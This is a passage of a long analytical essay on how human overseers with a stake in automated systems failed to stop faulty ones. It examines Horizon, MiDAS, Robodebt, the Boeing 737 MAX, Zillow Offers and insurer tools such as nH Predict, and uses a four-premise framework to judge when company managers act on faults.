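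Ismay may have sincerely believed in Horizon, but his warning shows how earlier decisions had made it risky for the Post Office to check the system. In terms of the stopping rule, each conviction gave the Post Office more to lose by stopping, so it had the most to lose from an honest review when the complaints had become hardest to dismiss.

In the same year, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. Nobody had told the postmasters. A note for the meeting set out three possible solutions and the risks of each. One solution was to correct the accounts through the normal refund process, which "could potentially highlight to branches that Horizon can lose data". The note also listed the possible effect on court cases in which postmasters disputed Horizon's figures. Sincere belief can't explain how these staff handled the bug, because they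 knew about a specific fault and treated the postmasters' learning of it as a risk.

The Post Office could have settled many disputes by looking at better records. Fujitsu kept logs of every keystroke at every branch and of known errors, and the Post Office had a contractual right to both. But the contract limited how many times a year it could request the keystroke data, and further requests cost money. When Seema Misra, a postmistress, asked for data for her defence, staff objected to the expense. According to the Court of Appeal, the disclosure officer in her case classed an article about Horizon's faults as sensitive because the defence could use it to blame the system. In July 2013, when another postmaster reported a phantom cheque, a senior official replied that "we have enough on" with requests to look into things. The High Court judge Peter Fraser later wrote that this attitude bordered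 on "fearfulness of what might be found".

An outside review eventually had much of the effect Ismay had predicted. In July 2012 the Post Office hired a firm called Second Sight to examine Horizon, and the firm learned of two defects that had affected 76 branches. Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that handled prosecutions for the Post Office, heard of its findings. In July 2013 he wrote *Advice on the Use of Expert Evidence* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), which concerned statements that a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had supplied for criminal trials. Jenkins had worked on Horizon since 1996 and had told courts that he fully believed it recorded data accurately. Clarke concluded that Jenkins had known about the bugs and had failed to mention them, in breach of an expert witness's duty. Clarke did not try to establish why. There is also a dispute about whether the Post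 Office had used Jenkins as an independent expert at all, a role that a Fujitsu employee could not properly fill.

Clarke advised the Post Office to find a different, independent expert and to tell past defendants about the bugs. He also persuaded it to hold a weekly call to collect fault reports in one place. After the third call, he heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes, and that some people did not want any minutes taken. He advised in writing that destroying such records could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. Newswav's *Post Office staff defended Horizon in 'an almost religious panic', inquiry told* reports that years later he told the public inquiry that part of the thinking inside the Post Office came from "an almost religious panic" that nobody should see Horizon discredited.

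Clarke had a stake too, because his firm had worked on the prosecutions that his advice put in doubt. The Post Office Project's *Clarke II* (2024) disputes his image as the man who stopped the prosecutions and points to other mistakes, including his advice on the start date for the review of old cases. His conduct is therefore mixed evidence about relying on insiders. He recognised the problem within weeks because he knew how the cases worked, and he bluntly told a client that did not want to hear it. But the review that followed still had serious gaps.

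The Post Office stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence in autumn 2013 but defended the system for another six years. It stopped only after more than 500 postmasters who had lost money, work or their liberty because of Horizon sued, in a court that could compel the Post Office to hand over documents. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He identified 22 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts, and found that Fujitsu could alter those accounts without the postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people whose cases it heard. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) explains that the court did so both because the defendants could not have had a fair trial and because prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience.

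There is still no full account of who knew what. Williams wrote in 2025 that a number of senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses, but he deferred the supporting evidence to a later volume. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), by a journalist who covers the case, attributes the final report's delay to letters that give people a chance to answer criticism before publication. The report had still not appeared at the end of November 2026, when police were focusing on 15 suspects and had questioned 12 of them under caution (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). No charging decisions are likely before the inquiry reports.

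The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced in *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* that compensation had reached about £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 people by September 2026. Some cases remain unexamined. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) covers roughly 100 postmasters whom the government's benefits department prosecuted with the Post Office's support. A later version of Horizon was still running in branches when Williams published his first volume, and he questioned whether it was as reliable as he had originally assumed.

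### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost $47 million. MiDAS compared claimants' records, decided whether the claimants had committed fraud, and set penalties. In most cases no employee was involved in the decision. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the agency demanded roughly five times the benefits in question.

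The agency badly needed money. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). Penalties went into a contingent fund that the agency held. The fund grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and most of it came from fines for fraud findings, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems. The same week that news of the system's error rate came out, state legislators voted to use $10 million from the fund to balance the state's budget.

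The agency and the legislature therefore both gained when MiDAS accused someone and the penalty stood. This does not show that anyone kept the system running for the money. Part of the growth came before MiDAS started, and some of the fines were for real fraud. Still, false accusations increased the fund, so managers saw no financial sign of a problem in the agency's accounts. They would have been alarmed much sooner if the system had wrongly paid out the same sums.

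Claimants also had trouble drawing attention to the problem. State auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Among those who did appeal, the finding of fraud was upheld in only 8% of cases. The system's overall error rate may differ, since innocent people may be more likely to appeal, but an agency that loses 92% of its appeals has good reason to check its other decisions.

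Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the first estimate of the error rate, 93%, came from a review of only some of the cases that MiDAS had flagged. The full review produced a lower figure and allowed a comparison between cases that the software had decided alone and cases in which staff had taken some part. The percentages below come from IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, and the numbers of wrong findings are calculated from them.

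| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Cases | Wrong | Approximate number of wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. This is the most direct evidence from any of these scandals that human checking can help, but nobody assigned the cases to staff at random, and the ones they saw may have been easier or better documented. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a thorough investigation to a single click.

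The 44% is just as important, because people took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud, more than a fifth of the total. Staff may have made these errors, even without a stake in the system, because they worked from the same bad information as the software. In an interim review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency reversed 47.5% of the findings. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged a claimant's quarterly wages, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging can make someone who earned all her money in one month look as if she was working during the weeks when she claimed benefits, and a clerk who sees only the average can't detect the mistake. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained also point to a fault in importing data, which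 left MiDAS without some information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in August or September 2015, after pressure from the federal government and around the time claimants filed a federal lawsuit. By the time the state's Auditor General issued a critical report, the agency had also begun to require staff checks. All of this pressure came from outside the agency. The agency apologised in January 2017, but the people it had accused waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

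According to another entry in the AI Incident Database, the agency kept using MiDAS after the scandal, with extra data analysis and a better appeals process, but it was unclear whether staff review had become meaningful. In 2026, Route Fifty recalled the case because Michigan was introducing AI tools into decisions about food aid.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with averages. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but Robodebt took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had correctly reported no income. Before Robodebt, staff had treated a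 mismatch in the data as a reason to investigate. Under the scheme, the department asked people to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old, and raised a debt if they could not.

Ministers and officials had promised savings of more than A$1 billion, and the government had budgeted for them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated in this way might have no legal basis. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the method in individual cases. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, so other claimants could not learn from them. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

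The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, when he examined the scheme in 2017. His office was independent of the departments, but it relied on them to explain the legal position and so lacked the information it needed to oversee the scheme effectively.

The scheme ended after a claimant, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded in September 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and ministers dropped the method in November. They later agreed to refund about A$721 million to 373,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

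The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 not to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its head had a prior professional relationship with one of the six. He had declared the conflict of interest and handed the decision to a deputy, but the inspector found that he had remained too closely involved. A former judge reconsidered the matter, and in February 2025 the anti-corruption commission announced that it would investigate.

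### Overseers who overrode the machine

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

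Petrov was an engineer who had helped write the instructions for the officers on duty, so he had some reason to want the system to work. He also knew that the satellites were new and that the military had rushed them into service. This knowledge helped him distrust the alarm, which supports the argument that insiders can be better overseers. His other stakes were unusual, because a mistake in either direction could have killed him and millions of others. He therefore had a far larger interest in getting the answer right than in protecting the system's reputation. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

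Petrov's superiors had more to lose from the truth. They first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to complete the duty log during the alarm. Petrov believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people who had designed the system. He moved to a less sensitive post and left the army early. His treatment corresponds to the penalty for raising the alarm in the stopping rule, and he suffered it even though he had been right. An officer who heard about it would have had one more reason to trust the computer the next time. Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later.

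A much larger body of evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and the screeners did not know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment by working out what each score should have been and comparing it with the one the screeners saw.

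The screeners paid attention to the scores in general, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. The clerks in Michigan may have had little more information than the software did. If so, that may explain the difference between the two offices better than motives do.

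The screeners may also have found it easier to override the software because they had not chosen it and had no obvious reason to protect it. Nobody has tested whether they would have done worse if their bonuses or reputations had depended on the software. The study measured only how often they followed the scores, so it does not establish that each override protected a child. It does show that ordinary employees can resist a faulty system in routine work, rather than in an emergency such as a nuclear alert.

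### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts receive a score, often with a recommendation, that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Judges have a stake in how their decisions look, though they do not profit from the software. The public may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have caused no harm. A judge therefore resembles the official in the stopping rule who takes the blame for harm but loses little by intervening, and has a reason to detain too many people.

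Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) examines the effect of adding a recommendation to a risk score. In Kentucky bail decisions, judges received a lenient recommendation in some cases but not in other, similar ones. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40%. The judges could already see the level of risk, so the recommendation added little information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow official advice bear less of the blame if something goes wrong.

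This can be good if fear of blame makes judges detain harmless people, because a recommendation to release them then corrects an existing distortion. But unsound advice provides the same cover. A fraud investigator who accepts a faulty score has the same excuse, and so does a manager who points to the software's approval rate. Green found that oversight can shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Albright's results suggest that operators can also shift some of it back to the system, in which case nobody may feel responsible enough to check.

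A natural response is to encourage people to override more. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges' overrides of a bail algorithm improved decisions. This is hard to measure because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether detention was necessary. The researchers estimated what would have happened under other decisions from differences between judges who handled comparable cases.

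The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking recent events.

The measure assumes that the decision is meant to predict misconduct before trial. A judge who releases a single parent despite a high score may be weighing the effect on the children, and the measure would count this as an error if the parent then missed a hearing. But a judge with better information and different aims would not usually produce results that resemble chance. For most of these judges, overriding more often would have made their predictions worse.

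A high override rate in the benefits office would not prove independent oversight either, since the caseworkers could be overruling good scores at random.

### Which cases become known

Horizon, MiDAS and Robodebt are well documented because they ended in court. An agency that corrects a software bug within days rarely produces more than a few emails about it. Suppose 1,000 public bodies learn of a serious fault in an automated system, and 990 correct it promptly while ten resist until a court intervenes. The public would read about ten scandals, just as it would if only 20 bodies had learned of a fault and ten had resisted. We therefore can't tell from the scandals alone whether overseers with a stake in a system fail 1% of the time or half of the time.

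Some failures also stay hidden, so the true number could be higher than the recorded one. Postmasters spent two decades establishing that Horizon was at fault. Capture, a program the Post Office used before Horizon, was probably faulty too, but the government only announced a wider investigation into the older software in October 2026. Successful overrides can also stay hidden. The Soviet military kept Petrov's decision secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

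The studies of screeners and judges avoid much of this problem because the researchers had records of routine decisions, whether or not anything went wrong. They could measure how often people followed a score and, with some assumptions, how often they were right to do so. But the screeners and judges had little stake in the software itself. To measure how often invested overseers fail, researchers would need a record of every serious warning that reached the people who had bought or built a system, including the warnings they acted on. No public body in these cases kept such a record, and the Post Office's attempt to start one led to the alleged order to shred the minutes.

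## The record in companies: house buying, aircraft and health insurance

A public agency can keep a faulty system for years without losing money, and Michigan's agency even collected money from its false accusations. A private company's customers can leave, its shareholders can sell and the people it harms can sue, so many people expect its managers to stop a faulty system without outside pressure. If this is right, a stake in the company makes someone a better overseer, because she loses money for as long as the fault continues.

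The argument needs four premises:

- Knowledge: the managers learn about the fault.
- Loss: the fault costs the company money, and not just its customers or the public.
- Power: someone in the company can stop the system.
- Personal cost: that person loses less by stopping the system than by keeping it.

The manager in charge can do better by keeping quiet about a fault even when it loses her company billions. Under the stopping rule, this happens when she bears a larger share of the cost of stopping than of the harm. A loss that appears in the next quarterly accounts will also worry her more than one that may arrive after she has changed jobs.

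### Zillow closes its home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It used software to estimate what a house would sell for some months later and based its offer to the owner on that estimate, so it overpaid if the estimate was too high. It then renovated the house and resold it.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year. The company blamed a backlog of renovations and a lack of operational capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later, its chief executive and co-founder, Rich Barton, announced that Zillow would close its home-buying business for good. He said that the "unpredictability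 in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Although it was closing its home-buying business, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Zillow also cut a quarter of its staff, or 1,600 to 2,000 jobs, depending on which press report of its workforce is right. Its shares fell 11% during the day and another 8% in late trading, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

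All four premises held. Zillow soon learned what its houses were worth, because it had to sell them. The company had paid the inflated prices itself, and Barton had the authority to close the business. Zillow could also afford the closure, since it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and Barton said that Offers had served only a small portion of Zillow's customers. An executive whose whole company depended on the software would have had more to lose.

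The case is also evidence that invested managers do not always escalate. Barton closed a large project of the company he had co-founded and publicly blamed the project's central idea. But the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that the company had first blamed a labour shortage, before it became clear that Zillow had misread the market. Zillow's managers may not yet have known in October how bad the forecasts were, or they may have known and preferred to blame the labour shortage.

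The direction of the error matters more than Barton's character. If the software had valued houses too low, owners who accepted its offers would have lost money, and Zillow would have made an unusually good profit on each house. Some owners would have refused, so the company might have noticed that it was buying fewer homes, but it would have had no $304 million write-down to explain to investors. The Zillow case shows that managers will act on errors that cost their own company money, but not what they would do about errors that cost other people money.

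### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017 as a new version of a much older aircraft. Its larger engines sat further forward on the wings, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving part of the tail.

MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a faulty reading indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. When the pilots pulled the nose up again, MCAS could activate again. This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

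#### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft as safe before airlines can fly it, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, act for the FAA when they approve a part or a test, but Boeing pays their salaries. The practice is nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. It fits the argument that overseers should know the system well, since a Boeing engineer may understand a flight control better than anyone at the FAA.

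After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported several cases in which authorised representatives had not given the FAA information that could have made the 737 MAX safer (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and the effect of faulty sensor readings, the two faults that later brought the aircraft down. According to Business Jet Traveler, the concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes.

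Boeing also had a warning from one of its own test pilots, who took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure in their work, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Many of the people checking the aircraft therefore thought they might suffer for doing the job properly, which undermines the fourth premise. The survey doesn't prove that any of them approved something they believed to be unsafe.

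Boeing as a company also had reasons to keep the design. It was competing with Airbus's new A320neo. JURIST's summary, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), lists production pressure first among the committee's five main factors. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. A prominent new flight-control function would have made that training harder to avoid.

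Reporting a concern to the FAA might not have been enough either. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing on some questions, against their own inspectors' recommendations.

#### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA knew the fault was real. Boeing told airlines how pilots should respond if the tail moved unexpectedly, and the FAA made those instructions mandatory. Boeing also began to change the software, called MCAS. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

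The FAA had some reasons for letting the aircraft keep flying. Its estimate covered decades and a much larger future fleet, and grounding the aircraft would have imposed large, certain and immediate costs. Officials also expected the instructions to pilots to reduce the risk until the new software was ready. But this assumed that pilots would respond correctly, which the simulator test had already put in doubt.

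A draft official report written about a month before the second crash judged the MAX compliant with the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, later responded that it was "compliant and not safe". An overseer asked only whether a system meets the rules can give a correct and reassuring answer even when the system is dangerous.

The loss premise eventually came true. Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*), and regulators around the world grounded its best-selling jet. With hindsight, a more cautious design would have been far cheaper. But the employees who kept to the schedule in 2016 benefited immediately, while the company paid for the fault two or three years later, and nobody could have told those employees in advance that the company would pay at all.

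Boeing and the FAA both promised to improve. Boeing said change was hard work that requires daily commitment, while the FAA maintained that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as AirlineGeeks reported in *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

#### How delegation has changed

Congress kept delegation but put limits on it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA approves the people who will act for it at a manufacturer and gives them advisers from its own staff. The Act also makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft to interfere with the work of the people acting for the FAA.

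A panel of outside experts, which the Act required, reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. The law had made retaliation riskier for supervisors, but some opportunities remained because managers could still affect the representatives' pay and their place in the order of layoffs.

In 2019 the FAA also took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began sharing that work with Boeing again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

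### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Boeing lost a great deal of money through its faulty system, but a health insurer can save money by wrongly refusing to pay for treatment. The premise that a company loses money when its system makes mistakes may therefore not hold for insurers.

Most Americans eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, have chosen a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before treatment, a process called prior authorisation. This can prevent unnecessary care, but it also lets an insurer spend less by refusing care that a patient needs.

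The incentive is especially strong for patients leaving hospital. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated from 2022 Medicare data that a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost an average of about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. An insurer that paid those prices would save about $12,700 by sending a patient home. If she needed skilled nursing care, she and her family would bear most of the harm, though the insurer might pay later, for instance if she had to return to hospital.

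#### How the tool works

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, and Optum, a health services company. In 2020 Optum bought naviHealth, which had developed a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. In one case from 2019, before the purchase, it appears to have predicted that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

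HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to a team's average, it would leave more room for unusual patients, but an employee would still have a reason not to grant many long stays.

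The medical news site STAT first reported the pressure on staff, and the Senate investigators relied on its reporting for this point. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, STAT found that clinicians had to follow the tool even when they disagreed with it. If that is accurate, UnitedHealth's human overseers had formal authority to depart from the prediction but a personal reason not to.

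UnitedHealth disputes this account. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that the company makes coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate investigators that the tool did not decide on admissions. The investigators' documents included a 2022 presentation in which a naviHealth employee "completes nH Predict" to determine the best placement for a patient. The company said the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool made such decisions.

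#### What the Senate investigation found

The subcommittee's Democratic staff obtained figures on how often UnitedHealthcare initially refused requests for care after a hospital stay. Insurers do not normally publish such figures.

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care that needed approval | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

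A regulator who saw only the first row would have noticed almost nothing, but the rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold. The first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests was 2022.

These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealth says it began using the tool in July 2019, but the steepest increases came after naviHealth took over the requests in 2021. New managers, new rules or other software could have contributed. The figures also cover requests to enter a facility, while the best-known accusations concern decisions to end a stay early. The investigators called the results troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

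Some of the refused care may also have been unnecessary. The subcommittee cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better. Those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose.

In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee reviewed a different automated model and learned that tests had produced faster reviews and more denials. The extra denials were a possible sign of a problem. According to the committee's internal minutes, however, they were cases in which earlier reviewers had missed evidence against the request. That explanation may have been right, but it was also convenient for a company that saves money on denials. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

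By January 2023, UnitedHealthcare employees knew that the company was experiencing "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for care after a hospital stay. They discussed using machine learning to identify which denials patients were likely to appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee suspected a narrower aim, because a wrongful denial that nobody appealed would not have received the same attention. Either way, the knowledge premise held at least in part, since the employees knew that many denials were overturned on appeal.

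Documents from CVS, another large insurer, show that it tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that the model threatened profits. Its staff called some of the approvals "mistakes". In 2022 CVS postponed a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward". Humana's refusals for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the hospitals' cost, though the investigators could not establish how far Humana used automation.

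#### Why appeals do not correct the incentive

Appeals could make wrongful denials expensive for insurers, but few patients appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials they reconsidered. So roughly one denial in ten was reversed, and about 2.9 million stood.

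At those rates, an insurer would still keep, on average, about $11,500 of the $12,700 it saves with each refusal. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges a much lower appeal rate, about 0.2%, for decisions linked to nH Predict, and alleges that about 90% of those appeals succeed. If both numbers are right, the company would lose, on average, less than $25 of the $12,700.

The lawsuit's 90% figure, like the figure from Michigan's appeals, covers only people who appealed, so it is not the tool's error rate, although it has circulated online as one. Federal inspectors examined a sample of denials from 2019, whether or not they had been appealed, and found that 13% met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. Their sample covered many insurers and kinds of care, so it does not give nH Predict's error rate either. Even at 13%, insurers would have wrongly refused almost 85,000 requests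 that year.

#### The lawsuit

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm classified his rehabilitation as complete, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

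The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether they did, and no court has yet ruled on that.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the development of nH Predict and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who made recommendations about care. Those records should show whether the alleged target existed and what happened to people who missed it. UnitedHealth objected that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions, a dispute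 the judge left for later.

UnitedHealth also has an internal AI Review Board, and the families asked for its records on nH Predict and the names of its members. The company argued that these were irrelevant, but the judge disagreed. Until the records become public, nobody outside the case can tell whether the board ever challenged the tool or which members had a stake in the savings.

The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

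### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether the treatment on a claim matches the patient's diagnosis. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that the company's doctors then signed denials in bulk without reading the files. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports the alleged speed as about one claim a second.

One of the original plaintiffs, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had been referred for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. Another plaintiff had been tested for vitamin D deficiency, according to Becker's *Cigna sued over new AI-powered claims system*.

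If the allegation is true, Cigna's doctors were overseers in name only. They had the training to spot a wrongful denial and the power to stop it, but they could not have learned anything about a patient in one second. PxDx would also be a simpler case than nH Predict, because oversight would fail even without a penalty for disagreeing, as long as the doctors worked at the expected speed.

Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. It had earlier argued that the patients offered no facts to support their description of an "illegal scheme", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna has also said publicly that it uses the software for common, low-cost procedures after patients have received them, so a denial affects who pays but does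 not prevent treatment.

That does differ from the case of a patient who has to leave a nursing home, but it doesn't restore the loss premise. A patient may not think a bill for a vitamin test is worth an appeal, so the company could wrongly deny many such claims and seldom hear about them. Cigna gains less directly when it runs a health plan for an employer that pays the claims itself. The employer then keeps the savings, and Cigna would gain from faster reviews and a satisfied client.

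A judge has dismissed part of the case, including the patients' direct claim for benefits. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and they no longer included Kisting-Leung (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October 2026 those two plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). No court has ruled on whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly.

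### Which premise failed

The entries for the two insurers depend partly on allegations that they deny.

| Case | Knowledge | Loss to the company | Power to stop | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Held | Held, within months | Held | Held |
| Boeing before the first crash | Failed: warnings did not reach the FAA | Held, but years later | Held | Failed: some staff feared the consequences of reporting pressure |
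| Boeing between the crashes | Held in part: Boeing and the FAA knew of the fault but relied on pilots to manage it | Held | Held | Probably failed: grounding had a certain and immediate cost |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Held in part: staff knew that many appeals succeeded | Failed: most wrongful denials would save money | Held | Failed, if the alleged staff target existed |
| Cigna's PxDx | Failed, if doctors did not read the files | Failed: few patients have reason to appeal a small bill | Held | Unknown |

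In every case someone had the authority to stop the system or overrule it, so a lack of authority was not the problem. Most laws on human oversight also require that authority.

Lawsuits can make the loss premise true after the fact by making a company pay for harm to other people. If UnitedHealth's patients win, wrongful denials may turn out to have been bad for business. But the trial will start no earlier than December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury, and the managers who approved the tool may have left their jobs by then.

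## Whether managers of AI developers stop their own systems

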